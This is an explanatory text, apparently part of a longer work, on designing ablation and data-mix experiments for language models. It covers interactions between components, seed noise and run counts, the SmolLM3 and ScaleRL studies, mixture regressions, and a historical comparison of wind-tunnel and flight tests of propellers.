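### Three ways to arrange the runs

Suppose a team has a working baseline and eight candidate changes. In an add-one-in design, it trains the baseline and eight more versions, each with a different change. The nine runs measure what each change adds to the baseline.

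In a leave-one-out design, the team trains a system with all eight changes, then eight more versions that each lack one. This also takes nine runs, and it measures what the full system loses without each change.

The team can also adopt changes in sequence. It tests one change against the baseline, keeps it if it helps, and tests the next change against the improved system. Each change again requires one run, but whether the team keeps a change now depends on which ones it tested earlier.

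All three designs change one thing at a time, and all three can mislead when components affect each other. Take two components, X and Y, with these losses:

| Components in the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3.00 |
| X only | 2.98 |
| Y only | 2.98 |
| X and Y | 2.98 |

A team that adds X and Y separately finds that each lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.98. It may expect 2.96 from the pair, but it gets 2.98. A team that starts with both and removes one at a time sees no change, because the remaining component still provides the full gain. If it concludes that both are useless and drops them, the loss goes back up to 3.00. A team that adopts changes in sequence keeps whichever component it tests first and rejects the other. It ends up with a good, simple network, but if it tested X first, it credits X in its notes with a gain that Y could have provided equally well.

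This pattern is likely when two components fix the same problem, such as unstable training. The opposite pattern occurs when two components work only together. If X alone and Y alone both leave the loss at 3.00 and the pair lowers it to 2.98, a team that adds one component at a time to the baseline will reject both. A team that removes one at a time from the full system will credit each with 0.02, and the two credits will add up to twice the actual gain.

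### Factorial designs

The table above contains every combination of X and Y, which makes it a factorial design. It lets the experimenter calculate the effect of X separately for networks without Y and with Y:

effect of X without Y = 2.98 − 3.00 = −0.02

effect of X with Y = 2.98 − 2.98 = 0

The difference between the two, 0.02, is the interaction. An interaction of zero would mean that the gains simply add up.

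Durand and Lesley tested 48 propellers in a full factorial design. They could therefore compare uniform with variable pitch in 24 pairs that were otherwise identical, and see whether the ranking was the same for wide and narrow blades.

Factorial designs also use runs efficiently. Three components give eight combinations, each trained once. Comparing the four runs that include X with the four that don't gives the average effect of X, and the same eight runs also give the average effects of Y and a third component, Z. An experimenter who changed one component at a time would need 16 runs to average over as many for each effect, with four runs of the baseline and four of each of the three variants.

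The trouble, as with any grid, is the cost. Eight components make 2⁸ = 256 runs, against nine for a leave-one-out study.

Statisticians reduce the number of runs by testing only a chosen fraction of the combinations, but then some effects become impossible to separate. Suppose that X and Y behave as in the table, Z has no effect, and the experimenter runs four of the eight combinations: none of the components (loss 3.00), X with Y (2.98), X with Z (2.98), and Y with Z (2.98). The two runs with Z average 2.98 and the two without it average 2.99, so Z appears to lower the loss by 0.01. This apparent benefit comes entirely from the interaction between X and Y. An experimenter who can't run all eight combinations has to assume that such interactions are small, or else pick the few pairs that seem likely to interact and run all four combinations for each.

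### Telling an effect from noise

Real losses vary with the random seed, unlike the exact ones used so far. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), which compares many transformer variants, reports a loss of 2.245 ± 0.005 early in training for the plain transformer, which has 223 million weights.

Suppose the final loss has a standard deviation of 0.005 across seeds. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.005, or about 0.007. Even if a component has no effect, about one comparison in twenty will show a difference of more than 0.014 in either direction.

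To detect smaller effects, the experimenter has to train each version with several seeds and compare the averages. The usual standard allows a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference where none exists and asks for an 80 per cent chance ("power") of detecting a real difference of a given size. If σ is the seed standard deviation and δ the difference to detect, the number of runs for each version is

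n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / δ².

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With σ = 0.005, this gives:

| Real difference in loss | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 4 |
| 0.005 | 16 |
| 0.003 | 44 |
| 0.001 | 393 |

The formula treats σ as known. If the experimenter has to estimate it from the same few runs, the smaller run counts in the table need to be somewhat larger. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs. Wen and colleagues used a difference of 0.003 as the threshold for accepting a change in their optimizer sweeps. Detecting a difference of that size takes 88 runs across the two versions.

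Picking the best of many noisy runs exaggerates gains further. If a team tries 100 variants that have no effect and trains each once, the lowest measured loss will on average be 2.5 standard deviations below the true loss. With a standard deviation of 0.005, that is an apparent gain of 0.0125, several times larger than many real improvements. With ten such variants, the apparent gain is about 0.008.

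One remedy that takes little compute is to retrain the winner with new seeds. Luck doesn't carry over, so a useless variant's lead disappears on average. Retraining is especially important for teams that adopt changes in sequence. Suppose a useless change scores 2.99 by luck when the true loss is 3.00. If the team adopts it and records 2.99 as the loss to beat, a later change that lowers the true loss by 0.008, to 2.992, will probably look like a failure.

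### What Hugging Face tested for SmolLM3

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company built SmolLM3, an open language model with 3 billion weights, trained on 11 trillion tokens. The team's rule was to test every change to a proven design before adopting it. The playbook recommends starting from an existing architecture, testing one promising change, making it part of the baseline if it works, and then testing the next. Where the budget allows, it suggests testing the changes individually and adding a leave-one-out analysis, but it advises against trying every combination.

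Most of the architecture tests used a copy of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, a plain transformer with 1.2 billion weights. Each run trained on 45 billion tokens from a fixed mixture of educational web pages, Python code and mathematics, and took about a day and a half on eight GPUs. By the 6ND rule, each run used roughly one six-hundredth of the final model's compute. For some tests, the team also trained the full 3-billion-weight design on 100 billion tokens. In its experience, a change that does harm in a small run can be ruled out for the large one, but an improvement may not carry over.

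The team compared the loss curves and the scores on multiple-choice benchmarks. To save time, it used only 1,000 questions from each benchmark, which adds noise. If a model answers half of them correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. The team dropped one benchmark because its scores were too noisy.

| Change | Result in the small runs | Decision for SmolLM3 |
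|---|---|---|
| Attention heads share their stored keys and values | 4, 8 or 16 sets about as good as 32; 1 or 2 clearly worse | Used, with moderate sharing |
| Input and output share one table of word vectors | About as good as a larger model with two tables | Used |
| Tokens can't attend to other documents in the same sequence | No difference, apart from a small gain on one benchmark | Used |
| Every fourth layer gets no information about word order | Similar | Used |
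| No weight decay on the word vectors | Nearly identical | Used |
| Z-loss, a penalty on very large outputs | No difference | Rejected |

Attention lets each token in a transformer draw on earlier ones. It has several heads, and each normally stores its own keys and values for every earlier token. These take up a lot of memory when the model generates text, but sharing them among heads reduces the amount.

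The attention test also showed how hard it can be to change only one thing. Giving all 32 heads their own keys and values would have raised the model's size from 1.24 to 1.34 billion weights, and a larger model might have done better for that reason alone. The team therefore cut the number of layers from 16 to 14, which brought the size down to 1.20 billion but meant that the two versions differed in depth as well as in attention. The team also compared the model with a shared table of word vectors to two models with separate tables. One had the same 16 layers and 1.46 billion weights, and did about as well as the model with the shared table. The other had only 12 layers and 1.2 billion weights, and did worse, so at that size the weights were more useful in extra layers than in a second table.

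Three of the changes that the team adopted had made almost no difference in the small runs, but the team wanted them for other reasons. Separating documents speeds up training on very long sequences, leaving out word-order information in some layers was meant to help with long texts, and another group had found that removing weight decay from the word vectors made training more stable. The team used the small runs to check that the changes did no harm. A single pair of runs is a weak check, because with a seed standard deviation of 0.005, an experimenter who requires a difference of 0.014 would miss a real harm of 0.005 about nine times in ten. Several missed harms could add up. The team partly guarded against this by training one version with all three changes, and its results were also nearly identical to the baseline's.

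Z-loss did no harm either, but the team left it out because their implementation slowed training. The team did not test some other options. They couldn't compare a newer form of attention from DeepSeek because Hugging Face's training software did not yet support it. They also decided against QK-norm, which rescales some of the quantities inside attention, because another group had found that it hurt performance on long texts.

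Ablations and debugging took 161,280 GPU-hours, equal to 58 per cent of the 276,480 that Hugging Face used for the main training run. Of these, 69,120 went to ablations before the main run, 46,080 to ablations on a later training phase, and 46,080 to debugging and a restart after an unexpected fault. The first group of ablations is listed as 20 days in the accompanying text but 15 in the table of compute use, and only 15 fits the total. The ablations alone, more than 100 experiments, took 115,200 GPU-hours, equal to 42 per cent of the main run.

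Repeating runs dozens of times takes so much compute that few teams do it. One of the small models took about 300 GPU-hours to train. To settle one question about a difference of 0.003, the team would have to train 44 of them for each of two versions, which would take about 26,000 GPU-hours. That is more than a third of the compute it used for all its ablations before the main run.

### A leave-one-out study in reinforcement learning

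After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and the training procedure makes successful attempts more likely. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare versions of this procedure, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights that was learning to solve mathematics problems. In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems.

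They measured the pass rate, which is the share of correct attempts, on 1,000 held-out problems after every 100 steps. To each run they fitted an S-shaped curve,

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where R is the pass rate, R₀ its starting value and C the compute, counted here in GPU-hours. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its gain, and a larger B makes the curve steeper. The curve separates components that raise the ceiling from those that only help the model get there sooner.

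The experiments combined two of the designs described above. First the researchers added changes one at a time to a baseline, in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and put the alternatives back one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. ScaleRL has eight main components:

| Component | Alternative |
|---|---|
| The model gets its new weights as soon as they are ready, even in the middle of an attempt | Writing attempts and updating weights take turns |
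| CISPO, a formula for turning rewards into updates | DAPO, an older formula |
| 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer | Lower precision |
| Errors averaged by problem | Errors averaged by attempt |
| Rewards rescaled over the whole batch | Rewards rescaled within each problem |
| Problems dropped from a batch when all attempts score the same | All problems kept |
| Problems retired once the model solves them 90 per cent of the time | All problems used again |
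| Long reasoning cut off by a set phrase | Long answers penalised |

Testing every combination of these eight components at 16,000 GPU-hours per run would have taken 4.1 million GPU-hours, ten times the compute of the whole project.

The 32-bit arithmetic gave very different results in the two designs. When Khatri and colleagues added it to the baseline, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61, but removing it from ScaleRL hardly changed the ceiling. Similarly, the CISPO formula gave a large gain over DAPO at first but about the same ceiling in the complete recipe.

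This looks like the case of X and Y. One piece of software generates the model's attempts and another updates its weights, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. DAPO is sensitive to such mismatches, and 32-bit arithmetic reduces them. Khatri and colleagues suggest that 32-bit arithmetic helps most with formulas like DAPO's, which would explain why it mattered little once CISPO was in place. The leave-one-out runs can't confirm this on their own, because they include ScaleRL with both components, without CISPO, and without 32-bit arithmetic, but not without both. Adding that run would complete the factorial table.

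The researchers trained ScaleRL three times to find out how large a difference had to be to be meaningful. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, so the researchers adopted 0.02 as their margin of error. The increase from 0.52 to 0.61 is well outside this margin, although the baseline's ceiling was fitted to a short run because training became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. All the leave-one-out ceilings fell within the margin, but increasing the batch from 768 to 2,048 attempts per step had a clear effect. It raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, though the model learned more slowly at first.

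Three runs are better than one, but they give only a rough estimate of the noise. If the results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the one calculated from the three runs.

Because the ceilings are so close, the case for most of the components rests on efficiency. Khatri and colleagues fixed the ceiling, A, at its average over all the runs, refitted the curves and compared the values of B, which measures efficiency. B was 2.01 for CISPO and 1.77 for DAPO. They acknowledge that the margin of error for B is hard to estimate. In their longest run, fitting different stretches of the same data moved B between 1.56 and 1.70, so smaller differences in B are weak evidence.

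The researchers also tested the curve itself by fitting it to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and predicting the next 8,000. The predictions were close, but with the values they give for ScaleRL (A = 0.61, B = 1.92, C_mid = 2,542), the model makes 90 per cent of its total gain by 8,000 GPU-hours and only another 7 per cent by 16,000. Their run of 100,000 GPU-hours, with the larger batch, is a harder test because the pass rate rose more slowly. A curve fitted to the first half of that run also closely matched the second half.

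Khatri and colleagues argue for keeping all the components, even though most made little difference to the final ceiling. When they removed 32-bit arithmetic from the recipe for a much larger model, results got worse. CISPO needs less tuning than DAPO because it worked about equally well over a range of values for its main hyperparameter, while DAPO's ceiling changed with the value chosen. These are good reasons to keep 32-bit arithmetic and CISPO, but they don't show that the other six components are worth the extra complexity.

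### Gains without explanations

An ablation can show that a component helps without showing why. A well-known example is Noam Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), which changed a part of the transformer called the feed-forward block. The usual block multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁, applies a simple function f to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂:

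W₂ · f(W₁x).

Shazeer's versions multiply x by a third matrix, V, and use the result as a gate, multiplying the two intermediate results number by number:

W₂ · (f(W₁x) × Vx).

Shazeer made the matrices narrower so that adding a third did not increase the number of weights. Several gated versions reached a lower loss than the usual block. He offered no explanation and jokingly attributed their success to "divine benevolence", but model builders adopted the idea. According to Hugging Face, one of his versions, SwiGLU, is now the de facto standard in large language models, with a few exceptions such as Google's Gemma 2, which uses another of his versions.

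The 2021 comparison of transformer variants tested gating again. Four of its results form a small factorial table. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and GELU is a smoother alternative. All four networks have 223 million weights, and the numbers are final losses:

| Function | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.865 | 1.832 |
| GELU | 1.863 | 1.807 |

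The gate lowers the loss by 0.033 with ReLU and by 0.056 with GELU. Switching from ReLU to GELU lowers it by only 0.002 without a gate but by 0.025 with one, which suggests an interaction of 0.023. The final losses have no reported spread across seeds. Early in training, the spreads for these four networks were between 0.005 and 0.010, and noise of that size would give the interaction a standard error of about 0.015. The gate's benefit is therefore convincing, but the interaction may be due to chance. Benchmark scores were less consistent than the loss. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, adding a gate to ReLU improved the loss but reduced the score on one question-answering test from 24.60 to 21.96.

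Shazeer at least isolated the change that produced the gain. Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) that many authors proposed several changes at once, without proper ablations, when only one of them was responsible for the better results. Sometimes the gain came from more careful tuning, as it largely did with AdamW's challengers. Lipton and Steinhardt did not think that ablations were always necessary or sufficient for understanding a method, and they also recommended checking how robust a result is and examining a system's errors.

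Since then, ablations have become common in deep learning papers, and some developers publish much more than a final table of results. Hugging Face, for example, released the configuration files for its architecture tests and described changes it rejected. Practice is still uneven, especially in reinforcement learning for language models. Khatri and colleagues note that several companies have described their training recipes in detail without publishing extensive experiments to show why their choices are better than the alternatives.

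The purpose of an ablation can also limit what readers learn from it. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) argues that researchers often run ablations to justify a design they have already chosen rather than to understand how the network works. Researchers with that aim tend to test the new component they want to promote and leave the older parts untested, even though those parts may account for more of the system's performance.

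## Choosing a data mix from small runs

Developers usually train a language model on text from several sources, such as web pages, code, scientific papers and mathematics, and they also have to choose what share of the training tokens comes from each. The shares can matter a good deal. In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 64 models of one billion weights each on different mixes of the same sources, and the models' scores on one word-prediction benchmark ranged from 18.9 to 33.5.

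A leave-one-out ablation is harder to interpret for a data mix than for an architecture. If a team removes code from the mix but keeps the number of training tokens the same, it has to add tokens from other sources. Any change in the loss then comes partly from removing the code and partly from adding the other data.

### Why one share can't change alone

With k sources, the shares h₁, h₂, …, hₖ can't be negative and must satisfy

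h₁ + h₂ + … + hₖ = 1.

Suppose a mix is 60 per cent web text, 20 per cent code and 20 per cent mathematics, and the team wants to try 30 per cent code. It can take the ten points from the web text, from the mathematics, or from both in proportion. Each option is a different experiment, so the effect of more code is undefined until the team decides what to cut.

Food and chemical researchers have the same difficulty with recipes, and statisticians call studies of this problem mixture experiments. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Mao and Du, 2026) applies the methods of these experiments to training data, using formulas that Henry Scheffé published in 1958.

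With many sources, a full grid again requires too many runs. If shares vary in steps of one eighth, the number of possible mixes grows from 45 with three sources to 735,471 with 17. Researchers therefore train small models on a sample of mixes, fit a formula that predicts the loss from each source's share, and look for the mix with the lowest predicted loss.

### The regression method

Liu and colleagues used 17 sources from the Pile, a public collection of text, and proceeded in four steps:

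1. Sample the mixes. A computer drew 512 sets of shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random positive numbers that sum to one. The draws followed the amount of text available, so small sources seldom received large shares. Some mixes were spread over many sources, while others came mostly from a few.
2. Train a proxy model on each mix. Each proxy had one million weights, not counting its word vectors, and trained on one billion tokens.
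3. Fit a formula from shares to loss. The loss came from held-out web pages in Pile-CC, the Pile's general web source. Liu and colleagues tried a linear formula and LightGBM, a program that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.
4. Minimise the predicted loss. The fitted program can score a million mixes in under ten seconds. Liu and colleagues averaged the 100 best and trained the large model on the result.

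By the 6ND rule, training the 512 proxies took about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 2 per cent of the compute for a single model with one billion weights and 25 billion tokens. For the same compute, 512 short runs of 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than 128 longer runs of 0.8 billion each.

The method assumes that if one mix beats another in a tiny model, it will also do so in a large one. Liu and colleagues call this rank invariance. To test it, they compared the predicted order of 64 new mixes with their actual order in models of one billion weights. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with LightGBM and 0.88 with the linear formula.

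The chosen mix averaged 47.3 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 45.1 for the proportions the Pile's creators picked by hand. But a model trained only on web text from Pile-CC averaged 46.8, so most of the improvement was possible without searching for a mix.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, whose work first circulated in 2024, wrote down an explicit formula. The loss on text from source i is

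Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ × exp(tᵢ₁h₁ + tᵢ₂h₂ + … + tᵢₖhₖ),

where cᵢ, kᵢ and the t's are constants to fit. A negative tᵢⱼ means that training on source j lowers the loss on source i. To get the total loss, the experimenter weights each Lᵢ by its source's share of the evaluation text. More code usually lowers the loss on code and raises it on other text, so the lowest total often comes from a balance.

Ye and colleagues fitted this formula to 24 mixes of code, books and web pages, then predicted eight others. The average error was under 0.01 for books and web pages and 0.037 for code.

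The researchers trained models of 70 to 410 million weights on 20 mixes and used scaling laws to estimate how each mix would perform in a model of one billion weights after 100 billion tokens. They then fitted the mixing formula to those estimates. They did not rely on rank invariance because other researchers had found that the order of mixes can change with model size and training tokens. The resulting mix reached the default mix's final loss with 73 per cent as many training steps.

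### A toy example with three sources

Suppose that a team trains six proxies on web text, code and mathematics. The losses below are invented:

| Web | Code | Mathematics | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.00 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.36 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.76 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.78 |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 2.88 |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 3.36 |

The team fits one of Scheffé's formulas, which has a term for each source and a term for each pair. With w, c and m for the three shares, the single-source runs give the first three coefficients directly. The coefficient for web and code depends on how far their half-and-half mix falls below the average of the two single-source losses:

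4 × (2.78 − (3.00 + 3.36) / 2) = −1.6.

The same calculation for the other pairs completes the formula:

L = 3.00w + 3.36c + 3.76m − 1.6wc − 2.0wm − 0.8cm.

Using calculus, the team finds that the predicted loss is lowest, at 2.752, for a mix of 60 per cent web, 30 per cent code and 10 per cent mathematics. The team never trained on this mix, so it would now do a run with it to check the prediction.

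The formula also shows why the question about 30 per cent code had no single answer. At 60, 20 and 20 per cent, the predicted loss is 2.760. Moving ten points from mathematics to code lowers it to 2.752, but moving them from web text to code raises it to 2.772.

A formula without the pair terms would be a poor guide because it predicts the same gain from every percentage point moved to the best source. Its minimum is therefore always at 100 per cent of one source, here web text, with a loss of 3.00. The six-run design also has as many coefficients as runs, which leaves no extra runs to average out seed noise, so real studies usually train more mixes.

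Mao and Du fitted this kind of formula to the 512 RegMix proxies. With 17 sources, the formula has 153 terms, and a penalty on complexity reduced these to 80. The four pair coefficients largest in magnitude were all negative, and each paired Pile-CC with a specialised source: arXiv papers, biomedical articles, legal opinions or code. Mao and Du conclude that these specialised sources are weak alone but valuable in combination with web text.

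The sign of the coefficient is not enough to support this conclusion. A negative coefficient means that a mix has a lower loss than the average of its two ingredients, but the mix can still be worse than the better ingredient alone. In the toy example, if pure mathematics had a loss of 5.50 and the pair coefficient were still −2.0, adding even 1% mathematics to pure web text would raise the loss.

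At one billion weights, the formula with pair terms ordered 94 per cent of pairs of mixes correctly, compared with 86 per cent without those terms and 93 per cent for LightGBM. With only 64 mixes to compare, the one-point gap between the formula with pair terms and LightGBM means little. Mao and Du also calculated which mixes would be most informative to train on. Nearly all the shares in those mixes were zero, one half or one, as in the toy example. In a simulation, this design needed about a quarter fewer runs than random sampling to reach the same accuracy. But the simulation assumed that their fitted formula was correct, which favours a design built for that kind of formula.

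### Adding model size and training tokens

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put the shares, the model size N and the training tokens D into one formula. The simpler of their two versions is

L = E + 1 / (C₁h₁^γ₁ + … + Cₖhₖ^γₖ) + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is a constant. The second term gives the effect of the mix, and the last two terms fall as the model and its training set grow. The team fits all the constants to the results of small runs.

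In the first version, the shares appear only in the second term, so the best mix is the same for every N and D. In the second version, A and B also depend on the shares, so a source can be more useful to a large model than to a small one, and the best mix can change with scale. For seven sources, the first version has 19 constants and the second has 33.

Shukor and colleagues fitted both formulas to language models of 412 million to 1.4 billion weights, then predicted losses for models of 3 and 7 billion weights on new mixes. The simpler formula's average error ranged from 0.3 per cent on one web source to 4.5 per cent on Wikipedia. The larger formula halved the error on Wikipedia but doubled it on code, so its extra constants were not a clear improvement.

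The small runs took 2.5 × 10²² operations, about four times as many as training one 7-billion-weight model on 150 billion tokens. Other teams could use much less compute, because 10 to 20 mixes were enough for a good fit in separate tests. The compute saved also grows with the size of the final model.

Shukor and colleagues kept the learning rate constant in most runs, which let them use several points from each run as separate values of D. Large models are usually trained with a falling learning rate, so they repeated one experiment with a falling rate. The best shares for four sources were nearly the same, at 35, 18, 30 and 17 per cent with the falling rate and 34, 17, 32 and 17 per cent with the constant rate.

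### How often small runs pick the better corpus

Developers also use small runs to choose between finished corpora, which may differ in web-page filtering and deduplication as well as in data mix. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often such choices are right. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to one billion weights, on 25 corpora, using three random seeds and about 100 tokens per weight. The project took roughly 820,000 GPU-hours.

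The 25 corpora make 300 pairs. The winner of each pair was the corpus whose billion-weight models had the higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Ranking the corpora by the scores of models with 150 million weights identified about 80 per cent of the winners, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Training one of these smaller models takes about 2 per cent of the compute needed for a billion-weight model.

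That leaves about 60 pairs in the wrong order. Some of these mistakes would matter little, because the total includes pairs of corpora with nearly equal scores and counts them the same as pairs with very different scores.

The result is also weaker than the 93 per cent for RegMix's mixes. One likely reason is that random mixes include some very bad ones, which are easy to tell from good ones, while the 25 corpora were mostly serious candidates. Benchmark scores are also noisier than the loss. At one billion weights, the standard deviation across seeds reached two percentage points for some corpora on most benchmarks.

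Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to each corpus and extrapolating to one billion weights. In principle, extrapolation can detect when a corpus that is worse for small models becomes better for larger ones, which a ranking at one size can't do. But none of the eight methods beat ranking the corpora at a single size with the same compute.

How well small models predicted the best data mix depended heavily on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, they predicted the winners with a tiny fraction of the full compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were much better than chance only when they came from partly trained models of the full size. Two programming benchmarks were too hard for small models, so their scores gave almost no information about the winner. When Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability the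 small models gave to a correct solution, instead of whether they solved the problem, the share of correct choices rose to about 80 per cent. This change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

### How the learning rate can change the winner

Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate and batch size by model size and used the same values for every corpus. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this common practice is unfair, because the team that trains the final model will tune its settings to the chosen corpus. A useful comparison therefore identifies the corpus that gives the lowest loss after tuning. The learning rate is what Google's tuning guide calls a nuisance hyperparameter.

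In one experiment, models with 125 million parameters were trained on DCLM, a large web corpus, and on a version of it with more of the duplicated text removed. At one ordinary learning rate, DCLM gave lower loss and higher benchmark scores. At a slightly higher rate, the more heavily deduplicated version did better on both measures. Each comparison used three seeds.

Wang and colleagues explain the reversal by looking at a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the evaluation loss changes by approximately

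−ηa + η²b.

Here a measures how well the gradient from the training text points in a direction that also lowers the evaluation loss. The second term comes from the curvature of the loss, which makes a long step less useful than the gradient suggests. As an invented example, corpus P has a = 1.0 and b = 4, and corpus Q has a = 0.9 and b = 2. At η = 0.01, P lowers the loss by 0.0096 and Q by 0.0088. At η = 0.1, Q does better, lowering the loss by 0.07 compared with 0.06 for P.

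Tuning every proxy on every corpus would solve this, but each would need its own sweep. Wang and colleagues instead propose training the proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, around 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, where the curvature term hardly matters. The proxies learn little at this rate, but the team needs only their ranking.

Wang and colleagues tested 23 corpora in more than 20,000 training runs. They tuned the large models separately for each corpus, then compared the resulting ranking of corpora with the ranking from the small proxies. When the proxies were trained at ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation between three kinds of proxy and a larger GPT-2 model was below 0.75. With rates below 10⁻⁴, it rose above 0.92. It also exceeded 0.95 between the 125-million-weight proxy and a different model with one billion weights. A team that trained full-size models only on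 the few corpora ranked highest by the ordinary proxies could end up with a loss more than 0.25 above the best available.

This is good evidence for models of up to one billion weights trained on each text once. The theory is weaker, since the proof covers only a much simpler model. Larger models call for caution because, at a tiny learning rate, the ranking mostly reflects how closely the training text resembles the evaluation text, and a source that becomes useful only late in training might rank too low.

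The 80 per cent in *DataDecide* therefore applies to fixed training settings. Those runs don't show how many of the 300 winners would change if each billion-weight model had its own tuned learning rate.

### What the chosen mix depends on

A fitted formula finds the best mix for a particular evaluation set. Shukor and colleagues looked for one mix to minimise the average loss over their seven training sources and another to minimise the loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. They trained a 7-billion-weight model on each. Each model had the lower loss on its own target, but on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the OpenHermes mix scored 37 per cent, the average-loss mix 32 and an even split of the sources 30. Liu and colleagues chose Pile-CC as their target because, among the losses they compared, its loss tracked performance on most benchmarks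 best, though they had expected Wikipedia's to do so.

The amount of text in each source also matters. Suppose a mathematics source contains 10 billion tokens and the best mix gives it a 10 per cent share. A proxy trained on 20 billion tokens takes 2 billion from this source and never sees the same text twice. A final model trained on one trillion tokens needs 100 billion, so it goes through the whole source ten times, and later passes may teach it much less. The formula of Shukor and colleagues assumes an unlimited supply, and Wang and colleagues leave open how to design proxies for repeated data. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) covers limited supplies by fitting the best share for different model sizes and amounts of target text, such as German or mathematics. The paper presents its law as a summary of training runs, not a derivation of the best share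 from first principles.

It is unclear whether the best data mix changes with model size. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) points out that the simpler formula of Shukor and colleagues amounts to assuming rank invariance. Their more complex formula predicted that, in models trained on text and images, the share of plain text should rise with model size. Yet when they trained models of up to 8 billion weights on the mixes from each formula, the results were about equally good. If the best mix did change with size, the loss was too flat around the minimum for the change to matter much.

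Later work supports moderate jumps in scale more clearly than large ones. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mix chosen with an 8-billion-weight model for a later phase of training beat a hand-tuned mix in a 16-billion-weight model. That is only a doubling, while RegMix went from one million weights to one billion. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) argues that tiny proxies become inaccurate when the goal includes mathematics and code, because they train too little to learn either. The paper promotes a rival method, but Magnusson and colleagues found the same problem with mathematics benchmarks.

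*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, a theoretical paper from 2026, offers a possible reason why the best mix changes with model size. It assumes that sources share basic skills but differ in specialised ones, which compete for a model's limited capacity. A larger model has more room for the specialised skills, so it may benefit from a different balance. The paper builds a formula on this theory and compares it with four earlier ones, including RegMix and the simpler formula of Shukor and colleagues. The new formula's mixes gave the lowest loss in all four settings tested, though no independent group has yet reported repeating the comparison.

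## Carrying results from small models to large ones

Most sweeps, ablations and data-mix studies use small networks, and developers must then decide what the results mean for a network hundreds of times larger. Propeller designers faced the same question about their three-foot models. In the summer of 1924, E. P. Lesley flew full-size propellers to find out how far he could trust wind tunnel results.

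### Five propellers on a real airplane

Durand and Lesley (1926), in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model*, compared five wooden propellers, each about eight feet across, with 0.37-scale models. Three differed only in blade width and the other two in pitch. Lesley ran the flight tests at the Langley laboratory in a Vought VE-7, and Durand tested the models at Stanford in front of a partial model of the same airplane.

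The airplane had no balance for measuring thrust, so Lesley calculated it. The pilot first glided with the engine turning just fast enough for the propeller to give almost no thrust, and Lesley worked out the drag from the airplane's weight and the angle of the glide. In powered flight, the thrust had to equal this drag plus the part of the weight that acted along the flight path. To find the power, Lesley relied on an engine he had calibrated on a test stand before and after the flights. The engine lost about 3.5 per cent of its power between the two calibrations. The flight angle was uncertain by half a degree, enough to put the thrust off by as much as 17 pounds, or 4 per cent in some cases.

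Thrust and power were both 6 to 10 per cent higher in flight than the model tests predicted, about 8 per cent on average. Durand and Lesley considered this too large and too consistent to be experimental error. The efficiencies mostly agreed to within 3 per cent, because efficiency is thrust times speed divided by power, and two errors of similar size in the same direction nearly cancel. The tunnel was therefore more reliable for finding the most efficient propeller than for predicting thrust.

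A model behaves like the full-size object if it has the same shape and the same value for every ratio that affects the result, a condition engineers call similitude. Durand and Lesley could match the shape and V/nd, the distance the propeller advances per turn, measured in diameters. They could not match the viscosity ratio, which Durand had earlier dropped because he expected its effect to be small. That ratio depends on speed times length, which was about eight times as great for the full-size propellers because they were 2.72 times as large and flew about three times as fast.

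Matching it would have required a wind 2.72 times as fast as the airplane's. To keep V/nd the same, the model's blade tips would also have had to move 2.72 times as fast as the real ones. At 1,600 turns a minute, the tips of an eight-foot propeller move at about 670 feet a second. The model's tips would have had to move at more than 1,800 feet a second, well above the speed of sound, and another of the ratios would then no longer have matched.

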